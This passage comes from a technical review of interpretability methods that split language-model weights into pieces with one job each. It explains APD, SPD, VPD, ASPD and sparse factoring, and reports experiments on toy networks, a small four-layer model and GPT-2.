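The groups of neurons they found in Llama for the Dallas question match the groups of features in Haiku. The same intermediate step, "Texas", appears in two models studied in different units, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of the transcoder. Sorting neurons into groups by hand is slow, and the same team has since automated it. *ADAG* (2026) sorts the neurons for the full set of capital questions into 64 groups and has an LLM describe what activates each group and what the group promotes. *LLMs Can Annotate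 Attribution Graphs* (August 2026) also uses language models for labelling.

Identifying the neurons in a circuit narrows the search for the responsible weights. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, so the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit have about 3.2 million, or 0.04% of the model's weights. But the circuit doesn't show which of those weights matter for the answer, and there are far more links between neurons than there are neurons. In the verb task, Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 links to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

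## How can a weight matrix be split into pieces with one job each?

Neurons and attention heads don't always do one job each, and transcoders replace the model's weights with new ones. Parameter decomposition instead writes the original weights as a sum of pieces, only a few of which the model needs on any one input. There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one.

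### How the inputs determine the split

The smallest example is the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. It splits into two rank-one pieces along the axes, but it splits equally well along the diagonals, or along any other pair of perpendicular directions:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

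The matrix itself gives no reason to prefer one split. Singular value decomposition can't decide either, because both singular values are 1.

Now suppose the matrix only receives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the split along the axes, the first piece turns (1, 0) into (1, 0) and the second turns it into zero, so each input needs only one piece. With the diagonal split, the two pieces turn (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so it needs both. The split along the axes is therefore better for these inputs. If the inputs were (1, 1) and (1, −1), the diagonal split would be better. If the inputs could point in any direction, almost every input would need both pieces of either split, which suggests that the matrix has one job that uses two dimensions.

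The same reasoning can produce more pieces than a matrix has dimensions. In the earlier example of superposition, a matrix $W$ stores "France", "Tuesday" and an open bracket as three directions in a plane. One can split $W$ into three pieces, each containing one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. A text in which only "France" is active then needs one piece. Singular value decomposition can't find this split because it gives at most two pieces here.

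### Four demands on the pieces

The current version of the method asks for pieces that meet four demands:

- The pieces add up to the model's weights.
- The model needs few of them on any one input.
- On that input, one can remove the others in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output.
- Each piece is simple.

Each demand rules out a decomposition that meets, or nearly meets, the other three. Treating the whole model as a single piece satisfies the first three but explains nothing. Splitting a matrix into its individual entries gives very simple pieces that add up correctly, but most inputs would need a great many. The demands also rest on the assumption that a model doesn't use all its parts on every input. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of weights that encode "Paris is the capital of France", which should be removable on any prompt where the model doesn't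 need that fact.

### The first method and its toy models

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which included every demand except the third. Each piece was a set of weights for the whole network, so one piece could cover a job that ran through several layers. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each piece contributed to the output. It then ran the network with only the highest-scoring pieces and adjusted them so that the output matched the original network's.

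The method kept the pieces simple by pushing down their rank. A matrix's rank is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. Rank changes in whole-number steps, so gradient descent can't lower it directly. The method instead penalized the sum of the singular values, each raised to a power below one. This penalty is larger for many small singular values than for one large value with the same total.

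Braun and colleagues first tested the method on the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, where the right pieces are the columns of the weight matrix. In one network with five features in two dimensions and another with 40 features in ten, it recovered the directions of the columns almost perfectly, but its pieces were about 7–11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that the penalty on rank conflicted with the requirement to match the output.

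Their second test was a network with 50 neurons that had to compute 100 functions, each of which takes a number $x$ and returns $x+\text{ReLU}(x)$. The trained network shared its neurons among the functions, but the method still found a piece for each function, and each piece used the same neurons that the network used for that function. Braun and colleagues then removed half of the pieces at random. The output barely changed if they kept the piece for the active function, and the error rose sharply if they removed it. However, some pieces also computed part of a second function, more often when the 50 neurons were divided between two layers. Apollo Research's *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), a summary from the organisation where the team worked, says that the results took a lot of tuning.

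The method also needed too much memory and computation for a language model. If each piece is as large as the network, a single piece of GPT-3 has 175 billion numbers, while a rank-one piece of a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix can be stored as 24,576 numbers.

### Why removal has to work in any combination

The first method tested one removal per input, dropping all the low-scoring pieces together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this isn't enough by describing an obviously worthless decomposition. It has an invented piece $\theta_x$ for every training text $x$, which gives the same output on $x$ as the original model when it runs alone. Each $\theta_x$ is marked as important on $x$ and unimportant on every other text. One more piece, marked as unimportant everywhere, makes up the difference between the sum of the invented pieces and the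 real weights.

These pieces add up to the model's weights, each text needs only one of them, and removing all the others at once does no harm. But they form a lookup table of the training data that one could write without looking inside the model. The table fails if one keeps $\theta_x$ and half of the other pieces, because those pieces were built for other texts and change the output on $x$.

The identity matrix has a less extreme version of this problem. Suppose that its inputs are the three directions at 120 degrees, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$. A genuine split has two pieces, and most of these inputs need both. One could instead use three pieces of the form $u_k u_k^{\top}$ and switch on only the one that matches the input, which returns the input exactly. The three pieces add up to 1.5 times the identity, but a leftover of −0.5 times the identity, marked as unimportant, corrects the total.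 This split looks better because each input needs only one piece. If one leaves in the second piece when the input is $u_1=(1,0)$, however, the result is

$$u_1+(u_2\cdot u_1)\,u_2=u_1-0.5\,u_2\approx(1.25,\,-0.43)$$

so the second piece was not removable after all.

Pieces can also cancel each other. Suppose that on some prompt one piece adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both would seem unimportant in a test that removes them together. Removing only one shifts the logit by 3, so both are important under the stricter demand, which better describes what the weights do on this prompt.

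The stricter demand has a practical benefit too, because it lets researchers combine explanations. Let $S_1$ be the pieces that the model needs on text $x_1$, and $S_2$ the pieces it needs on $x_2$. If the unimportant pieces are removable in any combination, it also does no harm to leave some of them in. A model that keeps both sets should therefore give nearly the right output on both texts:

$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\,\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f(x_1\,|\,\theta),\qquad f\Big(x_2\,\Big|\,\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f(x_2\,|\,\theta)$$

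where $\theta$ stands for the full weights. One could then start from single prompts and build up an account of a whole behaviour. With the lookup table, adding the pieces for one text would spoil the explanation of the other.

### Removing pieces at random

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) added the third demand to the method. It replaced pieces that spanned the whole network with rank-one pieces of single matrices, and it replaced gradient estimates of each piece's importance with learned predictions. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between its predicted importance and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 is always kept whole, while a piece with an importance of 0 may be kept, shrunk or removed. The output has to match the original model's every time. A penalty pushes the importance values down, so only the pieces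 the model needs should keep high values.

This worked better on the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. In the table, a perfect match would have a cosine similarity and a relative length of 1:

| Toy network | Method | Cosine similarity to true columns | Length relative to true columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Attribution-based | 0.998 | 0.89 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Stochastic | 1.000 | 0.99 |
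| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Attribution-based | 0.996 | 0.94 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Stochastic | 1.000 | 1.01 |

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also inserted an identity matrix into the middle of both networks. In the smaller one, five features pass through a 2×2 identity matrix. The stochastic method split this matrix into two pieces, which were important on nearly every input and added up to the identity. A method that rewards narrow pieces might instead have split it into five, one for each feature. The attribution-based method failed on this network.

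For the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, both methods split the input matrix into one piece per function, but they disagreed about the output matrix. The first method split it into about 100 pieces. The stochastic method found 50, many of which were important at once even when only one function was active. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the output matrix is a single block of rank 50 and that the earlier result came from a badly chosen number of active pieces. This is plausible, because no nonlinear function follows the output matrix to remove interference between separate pieces. But they weren't sure of the right answer beforehand, so this result is weaker evidence than the tests on networks whose columns they could check.

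The stochastic method also handled a three-layer version with 51 neurons and 102 functions, which had been too difficult for its predecessor. With a stronger penalty on importance, the 50 pieces of the output matrix split into roughly 100, which seemed to show that the method still depended heavily on tuning. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* attributes this to a mathematical error that had allowed importance values to become negative. Correcting the error removed most of the spurious splitting.

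### VPD step by step

The newest method in this line is adversarial parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues designed for language models. It is abbreviated VPD because APD already referred to the attribution-based method. VPD adds a search for the most damaging removals and a further penalty that favours simple pieces.

First, it writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and a remainder:

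$$W=\sum_k c_k r_k^{\top}+\Delta$$

Piece $k$ reads the direction $r_k$ and writes the direction $c_k$. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. The directions start at random, so the remainder $\Delta$ is large at first. Including it keeps the sum exact throughout training.

Second, a separate neural network predicts how important each piece is at each token position $t$, as a number $g_{k,t}$ between 0 and 1. The remainder's importance is always 0, because a finished decomposition shouldn't need it.

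In the stochastic method, each piece had its own tiny network, which assigned the piece's importance using only the strength $r_k\cdot x$ with which it was active. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains why that fails on text. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the two occurrences of "bank" may have the same vector, in which case the network has to give its piece the same importance at both. But the second is likely to matter more for what comes after "manager". VPD therefore uses one transformer for all the pieces. It receives the activations from every decomposed matrix and can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Judging by its dimensions, the transformer Bushnaq and colleagues trained has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model they decomposed.

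Third, the method removes pieces. For each piece and position it picks a number $\rho_{k,t}$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the piece by

$$m_{k,t}=g_{k,t}+(1-g_{k,t})\,\rho_{k,t}$$

For example, an importance of 0.2 and $\rho=0.5$ give a multiplier of 0.6. The importance network can guarantee that a piece stays in by giving it an importance of 1, but it can't guarantee that a piece is out. Such a large network needs this restriction because it could otherwise work out the answer itself and select a ready-made piece that produces it, as in the lookup table.

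Finally, VPD runs the model with the altered matrices and measures the KL divergence $D(\rho)$ between the original predictions and the new ones. Testing every combination is impossible, since even 100 unimportant pieces at one position can be fully in or out in about $10^{30}$ ways. VPD instead tests a random sample, with each $\rho$ anywhere between 0 and 1, and a second sample in which an optimizer adjusts the values of $\rho$ to make the divergence as large as it can.

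Random sampling alone would miss rare failures. Suppose the output is ruined only if 20 particular pieces all have a $\rho$ below one half. A random choice meets this condition about once in a million tries, but an optimizer can follow the gradient towards it. When Bushnaq and colleagues left out the worst-case search on a language model, they later found combinations that made the predictions worse than random ones.

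### The five loss terms

Training adjusts the pieces and the importance network together to lower the sum of five terms. The first two measure how much the removals change the predictions:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{worst}}=\max_{\rho}D(\rho),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{random}}=\mathbb E_{\rho}\big[D(\rho)\big]$$

The third keeps the number of important pieces low. For a batch with $N$ token positions it is

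$$\mathcal L_{\text{importance}}=\frac1N\sum_{t}\sum_k g_{k,t}^{\,p}$$

The exponent $p$ starts at 2, which makes training easier, and falls steadily to 0.4. At 0.4, a piece with an importance of 0.5 adds 0.76 to the penalty, so two half-important pieces add more than one fully important piece, which adds 1. This pushes the importance of each piece toward either 0 or 1.

The fourth term deals with pieces that do more than one job. Suppose that one piece reads "France" and writes "Paris", and another reads "Eiffel Tower" and also writes "Paris". Because they write the same direction, their sum is again a rank-one piece:

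$$c\,r_A^{\top}+c\,r_B^{\top}=c\,(r_A+r_B)^{\top}$$

If each job occurs at 1,000 positions, and never at the same one, the merged piece is important at 2,000 positions. The importance term is then the same for one merged piece as for two separate ones, so it gives no reason to separate them. VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}}=\frac1N\sum_t\sum_k g_{k,t}^{\,p}\,\log_2\Big(1+\sum_{t'}g_{k,t'}^{\,p}\Big)$$

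For the merged piece, the sum is $2{,}000\times\log_2 2{,}001\approx 21{,}900$. For the two separate pieces together, it is $2{,}000\times\log_2 1{,}001\approx 19{,}900$, or about 9% less. Bushnaq and colleagues found this formula mainly by trial and error. They also justify it by the number of bits needed to store a piece. An error in a frequently used piece does harm more often, so that piece needs more bits of precision.

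The fifth term keeps the remainders small. With $n$ decomposed parameters in all, it is their average squared entry:

$$\mathcal L_{\Delta}=\frac1n\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\big(\Delta^{l}_{ij}\big)^2$$

where $l$ runs over the matrices. For their language model, Bushnaq and colleagues weighted the terms as

$$\mathcal L=0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{worst}}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{random}}+2\times10^{-4}\,\mathcal L_{\text{importance}}+10^{-4}\,\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}}+10^{7}\,\mathcal L_{\Delta}$$

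The last weight is very large, but the squared entries it multiplies are tiny, and its exact value reportedly matters little. The weight on importance matters a great deal. If it is too high, the decomposition no longer reproduces the model, and if it is too low, too many pieces are important at once.

### How strict should the worst case be?

A search with no limits would reject even good decompositions. Suppose 10,000 unimportant pieces each add or subtract 0.001 from some logit, with random signs. Together they usually change it by about 0.1, which hardly matters. But an unlimited search could remove only the negative contributions, which would raise the logit by about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to call such pieces important, since the model isn't really using them.

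They solve this by preventing the search from tailoring the values of $\rho$ to a single text. When they evaluate a decomposition, the search must use the same values for every text in a batch, so it can only do well by finding flaws that affect many texts. In training, they carry the values over from one batch to the next and adjust them only three times per batch, which takes less computation.

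Bushnaq and colleagues justify this restriction by how people will use the pieces. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove one fixed set of pieces and then run the model on all kinds of text. That set is unlikely to match the random noise on some unrelated text, and even if it did, the damage would be limited to that text. This reasoning is sensible for editing, but it makes the standard depend on the intended use. They say they have no fully satisfying account of how much robustness an explanation needs.

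### Tying each piece to a feature

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, start from the same problem, that a matrix has many possible splits, but use features to choose among them. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns features and pieces at the same time. An encoder turns a vector $h$ from the residual stream into feature strengths $a_k$, as in a sparse autoencoder, and each feature switches one piece of the matrix on or off. The pieces then have to reproduce the matrix's own output:

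$$\hat y=\sum_k \mathbf 1[a_k>0]\,(r_k\cdot x)\,c_k,\qquad \mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert Wx-\hat y\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h(a)\rVert^2$$

The second part of the loss requires the features to reconstruct $h$, so that they represent something in the model and aren't just convenient switches. A fixed limit on the average number of active features (32 per token in the main experiments) replaces the penalty on importance.

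Cao and colleagues link each piece to one feature from the start. Ideally, they would measure how every piece affects every feature and train for pieces that affect only a few, but with 36,864 pieces and as many features, that would take about 1.4 billion interventions per training step. A transcoder is a special case of their scheme, ASPD, in which each piece reads the same direction that switches it on. ASPD allows the two directions to differ, so a piece could switch on in texts about geography and read which country the text mentions.

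ASPD leaves out two of VPD's main requirements, that the pieces add up to the matrix and that other combinations of removals be tested. Cao and colleagues tried adding both and found mixed or negative effects on their measures of quality. Without these requirements, the loss can't rule out the false split of the identity matrix. If "France", "Tuesday" and an open bracket each switch on their own piece $u_k u_k^{\top}$, the output is perfect whenever only one of them is active, even though the pieces add up to one and a half times the real matrix.

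The two methods also train on different targets. VPD compares the model's final predictions, so the training signal for an early matrix must pass back through all the later layers, while ASPD gets its signal directly from the matrix. But part of a matrix's output may be interference that later layers ignore. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a perfect reconstruction would include this interference, and pieces that reproduce it would describe something the model doesn't use.

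### Factoring a matrix into two sparse ones

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, use a different idea of simplicity. Their method (SWD) approximates a matrix by the product of two sparse matrices, which is the same as a sum of rank-one pieces whose directions consist mostly of zeros. It limits the total number of nonzero entries to a budget $K$:

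$$\text{minimize }\;\mathbb E\,\Big\lVert Wx-\sum_k c_k\,(r_k\cdot x)\Big\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_k\big(\lVert c_k\rVert_0+\lVert r_k\rVert_0\big)\le K$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries of a vector. Finding the best solution is computationally infeasible, so the method improves one factor while holding the other fixed, discards the entries that exceed the budget, and then switches factors. It has no importance network, and every piece is active on every input. To explain a particular behaviour, Yan and colleagues score the pieces after the decomposition by their effect on that behaviour and fix the low-scoring ones at their average activation.

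The method needs little data because the inputs affect the loss only through the average of $xx^{\top}$, the same kind of matrix that ROME uses to limit side effects. In a variant that needs no data, Yan and colleagues replace this average with the identity matrix. But the average omits the information that decided the first example. It is a multiple of the identity matrix both for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and for the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). SWD would split the identity matrix along the axes in both cases, because that split takes four nonzero entries and the diagonal split takes eight. VPD's criteria would favour the diagonal split in the second case.

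SWD therefore depends on the coordinates of the matrix. That is reasonable for the neurons of an MLP layer, but less so for the residual stream, whose coordinates one can rotate in models with RMSNorm. A sparse piece would generally not stay sparse after the rotation, whereas a VPD piece would rotate with the rest of the model and still meet all four requirements.

The product also only approximates the original matrix, and the errors add up when one replaces many matrices at once. Yan and colleagues then retrain the nonzero entries to predict text. Retraining makes the resulting language model more accurate, but the entries are no longer fitted only to what the original matrices do.

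### Measuring simplicity

All these methods need to measure how simple a piece is, and each uses a stand-in for simplicity: low rank, infrequent use, a link to one feature, or few nonzero entries. Rank is the most natural for a matrix, but as the merged "Paris" piece showed, a rank-one piece can do two jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a theoretical network in which 64 separate circuits fit into layers only 21 neurons wide. Groups of eight circuits share a neuron, so one rank-one piece can represent all eight. The frequency penalty addresses this failure, but they expect there may be others.

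Some jobs need more than one rank-one piece, such as passing a whole plane of vectors through unchanged, so VPD includes a way to group pieces afterwards. It looks for the grouping with the shortest description, where each use of group $i$ costs

$$\log_2 K_g+\alpha\,\text{rank}_i$$

The first part is the number of bits needed to name one of $K_g$ groups, and the second stands for the length of the group's description. Two pieces that are always important together should merge whatever the value of $\alpha$. If two pieces are equally common and each is important in half of the cases where the other is, then with 10,000 groups they merge only if $\alpha$ is below about 6.6. There is no independent way to tell which value of $\alpha$ is right. The procedure also counts pieces as important together only when they are important at the same token position, so it can't group the query and key pieces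 of an induction head, which may work at different positions.

A deeper difficulty is that weights with a short description can compute something complicated. Two rank-one pieces of an MLP layer's input matrix may be important equally often, even if one writes to a single neuron and the other to 3,000. But the effect of the second depends on 3,000 nonlinear functions and on whatever other pieces add to those neurons' inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is, and call finding one an open problem.

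A better measure might also help with jobs that a model does all the time. Requiring few pieces per input separates two jobs only if some inputs need one without the other. One of the developers concedes, in the discussion below the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that the method would struggle to distinguish many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position.

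## What has splitting the weights shown in language models?

Researchers can check the pieces of a toy network against columns they already know. Nobody knows the right pieces of a language model, so the evidence there is indirect. Researchers can test how well the model runs on only the pieces it supposedly needs, and whether changing a piece changes the output as expected.

Bushnaq and colleagues did both with VPD on a small model they had trained. It has four layers, each with six attention heads and 3,072 neurons, and a residual stream of width 768. About 28 million of its 67 million parameters are outside the embedding.

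### How many pieces the model needs

VPD split the 24 matrices in the attention and MLP layers and left the embedding whole. It started with 38,912 rank-one pieces. At the end of training, 9,972 of them were still in use, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At a typical token, 205 pieces, about 2% of those in use, had an importance above zero.

| Layer | Pieces in use | Needed per token |
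|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |

The number of pieces in use hardly depends on how many VPD starts with. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens in each case (the table uses a different cutoff). In transcoders, the number of active features grew almost in proportion to the transcoder's size. VPD therefore seems to avoid feature splitting, which its test of removing pieces in many combinations should prevent.

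To judge how much worse the model performs without the unneeded pieces, Bushnaq and colleagues report its loss and its "pretraining compute recovered". The latter is the share of the original model's training compute that had been used when its loss was the same as the cut-down model's.

| What stays in | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
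| Important pieces and random parts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last stretch of training improves a model very little, so a rise in loss of just 0.01 is equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute. Even so, the model is clearly worse when it runs only on its important pieces. It does better when random parts of the pieces judged unneeded stay in, so those pieces must be of some use together.

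OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered about a tenth of the compute while replacing the activations at only one layer, whereas VPD altered all four layers of its model. But GPT-4 is much larger, and the percentages are comparable only if the two models were trained about equally efficiently.

### How much damage the worst removals do

The pieces marked as unimportant should be removable in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by searching for the most harmful combination on 128 texts and measuring the KL divergence from the original predictions:

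| Steps of search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps the model is doing much worse than guessing, even though the search has changed only parts that the decomposition marks as unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, because an unlimited search would exploit harmless noise. They accept that the inactive pieces slightly affect the output, so a description that leaves them out is only mostly faithful, but it is far shorter.

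This is a reasonable defence of some failures, but it doesn't establish how many are acceptable. Even this search had to use the same removals for all 128 texts. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition and think one is achievable. They don't know whether this one is robust enough for combining explanations of single prompts.

### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once and measuring the rise in loss. There is no single fair way to count active units, because a cross-layer transcoder feature can write to several layers, while VPD uses pieces from two matrices for each MLP layer. The team therefore counted in three ways, including by total active parameters, and VPD had a lower loss for the same count in all three.

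However, the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output, whereas VPD was trained to reproduce the model's final predictions, which is much closer to what the test measured. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched the training objectives, VPD's overall lead disappeared.

VPD kept a narrower advantage over transcoders trained on final predictions, because it coped better when the set-up changed between training and testing. A transcoder can be trained on the original model's activations, or on activations that earlier replacements have already altered, and then tested in either set-up. Transcoders trained on final predictions overfitted to the set-up they were trained in.

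The two methods also gave similarly readable units. The test gave an LLM several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it wasn't, and the LLM had to pick the odd one out. VPD's pieces scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders if importance values below 0.1 were ignored. They scored better than the features of transcoders trained on final predictions.

### Attention spread over several heads

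VPD adds more on attention, because attribution graphs built from transcoders do not explain how the attention shares are computed. In this model, all six heads of a layer share one query matrix and one key matrix, so a single piece can write to several heads.

Let query piece $k$ read the direction $r_k$ and write $c_k^h$ to head $h$, and let key piece $m$ read $r_m$ and write $c_m^h$. Leaving out a constant factor, the score with which position $i$ attends to position $j$ is a sum over pairs of pieces:

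$$s_{ij}^h=\sum_{k,m}(r_k\cdot x_i)\,\big(c_k^h\cdot R_{i-j}\,c_m^h\big)\,(r_m\cdot x_j)$$

The matrix $R_{i-j}$ is the rotation that encodes the distance between the two positions. The middle factor depends only on the weights and that distance. The second layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 pairs, few enough to plot.

One pair accounts for most of the attention to recent tokens. Its query piece matters at 97% of positions and its key piece at nearly all. In several heads, the middle factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference. These heads therefore share a single "previous token" mechanism, which would look like several if the heads were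 studied one by one.

The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which matters on 16% of tokens. This pair directs attention back to tokens of these kinds, over short distances in some heads and long distances in others.

In a third example, one query piece is active on linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains", but it usually affects the output only if "it", "there" or "here" came before. Two key pieces match it. One responds to "it", and the other responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". In a phrase like "he was excited", the query piece is active but has no matching key. Together, the query and key pieces detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are", which tend to be followed by different text than "she is".

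It is a crude detector of grammar, because a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence. The two key pieces also tend to matter together with the same value pieces, but Bushnaq and colleagues didn't trace what later layers do with the information.

### From "princess" to "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 59%. To find the pieces that produce this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and searched for new importance values. This time they required only that "her" remain likely after "lost", under both random and worst-case removals. The search left 150 pieces.

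They then measured how strongly each piece directly affects later ones. If $a_k=r_k\cdot x$ is the strength of piece $k$ and $g_k$ its importance, the link from $k$ to $m$ is

$$A_{k\to m}=g_k\,a_k\,\frac{\partial a_m}{\partial a_k}$$

where the derivative leaves out every path that runs through another piece. These links hold only for this prompt. They show where the influence came from but not the function that turns one piece's strength into the next.

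On the first of the two strongest routes to "her", MLP pieces in the first layer respond to "princess", and the last attention layer carries the information that the person is female to the position of "lost". Removing the attention piece at the end of this route from the full model changed the model's top prediction to "his". On the second route, pieces in the third MLP layer respond to the verb "lost" and raise the probability of a pronoun.

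When Bushnaq and colleagues dropped the robustness requirement, six pieces seemed to be enough. They lie almost exactly on these two routes, and with only these pieces the model gave "her" a probability of 90%. This is well above the original 59%, which suggests that the six pieces raise "her" but leave out the parts of the model that favour other words. Under worst-case removals of the other pieces, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%.

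The 150 pieces do much better, with 44% in the worst case, but they are also an incomplete account. When the model runs on those pieces alone, it gives "her" a probability of nearly 100%.

Bushnaq and colleagues think much other research on circuits has the same problem, because it tests a circuit by ablating everything else in one fixed way. Their criticism would also apply to the small neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, who set everything outside the circuit to its average value.

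For "The prince lost", the search found 160 pieces, and 95 of the 150 from the first prompt reappeared at the same positions. The pieces that carry "female" were absent, as expected. This prompt also has a six-piece version, whose pieces are less specific to one gender. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only those six, the model answered "his". The model may therefore use "his" by default and change it only when something indicates a woman.

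### Closing the right bracket

After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 55%, and the search found 158 pieces behind this prediction. Two MLP pieces are mainly responsible for the choice of an *angled* bracket. Removing one lowered the probability to 16%, removing the other lowered it to 24%, and removing both lowered it to 5%. The model then shifted towards other closing marks, such as ")".

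Information about the opening bracket reaches "v" through attention, partly in two stages. The second layer brings some of it, which helps trigger a query for opening brackets in the third layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the third layer's attention output pieces at "v", the probability of ">" fell to 2% and the probability of ")" rose from 8% to 28%.

A piece can also be essential to the prediction without having anything to do with brackets. Removing one attention output piece in the last layer destroyed the prediction, but removing the circuit's other output pieces in that layer only lowered it to 50%. Bushnaq and colleagues think the essential piece sets the typical size of activations. Like a super weight, it is needed for many predictions but doesn't store their content.

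### Editing emoticons by hand

If the description of a piece is right, researchers should be able to change the model's behaviour by rewriting that piece. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Replacing the colon's embedding wouldn't work, because colons have many other uses.

They found six pieces in the third layer's MLP output matrix that are active on the first character of an emoticon and show little or no activity elsewhere. They chose one of these, kept its reading direction $r$, and replaced its writing direction $c$ with a multiple of the unembedding direction $u_o$ for the letter "o":

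$$W'=W-\left(c+\alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o\rVert}\right)r^{\top}$$

The minus sign is there because $r\cdot x$ is negative at emoticons. If $r\cdot x$ is −2 and $\alpha$ is 3, the edited piece adds six units of the "o" direction.

The edit made "o" more likely after the start of an emoticon, but it also changed predictions elsewhere. To judge these side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with small added matrices trained to make the same change. After training on 10 examples, the matrices disrupted predictions less than the hand edit did in the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon, but not in text in general. After training on 947 examples, they disrupted both less. The researchers say they picked emoticons because the model had a few pieces devoted to them, so most behaviours would probably be harder to edit.

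The experiment supports the description of what this piece reads, because the edit relies on the old reading direction to find emoticons. The edit discards the old writing direction, so the experiment doesn't test the description of what the piece originally wrote.

### Two athletes in GPT-2

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* reports a November 2025 test of the earlier stochastic method on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. The test used only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf".

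With so little text, most pieces are not needed, and training could use them to build a new, smaller circuit that gives the same answers. To discourage this, the researchers also replaced random subsets of the matrices and left the others unchanged. A new piece that depends on another new piece may then not work, because the other piece's matrix may not have been replaced.

The two sentences needed 96 pieces in total. In the first MLP layer, two pieces were active only for Bryant, on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one was active only for Woods, on "Woods". The researchers then removed the corresponding directions from the original matrix. With $\hat c$ and $\hat r$ for a piece's directions scaled to length one, the edit is

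$$W\leftarrow W-(\hat c^{\top}W\hat r)\,\hat c\,\hat r^{\top}$$

This made the right sport much less likely for the targeted athlete and had little effect on the other athlete. For Bryant, removing both directions had the largest effect, possibly because "Kobe" alone already suggests basketball. After the edit for Woods, the model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods".

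These are among the most specific associations found by splitting weights, and their location fits Geva and colleagues' finding that early MLP layers add a subject's attributes. But the pieces were chosen using two sentences that differ only in the athlete and the sport, so a piece that added everything GPT-2 associates with "Woods" would look the same as one that added only golf.

The same paper also shows that a decomposed model can closely match the original's outputs while differing from it internally. In a two-layer toy model, the method found the expected two-step induction circuit, with a single piece in each query and key matrix. The decomposed model's predictions were almost identical to the original's, but its first-layer attention differed noticeably, with a KL divergence of 0.385.

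### Single matrices in larger models

Cao and colleagues tested their method, ASPD, on one matrix from each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They also trained VPD and transcoders on the same matrices, treating each transcoder feature as a piece. They didn't include Yan and colleagues' sparse factoring, whose interpretability they consider limited.

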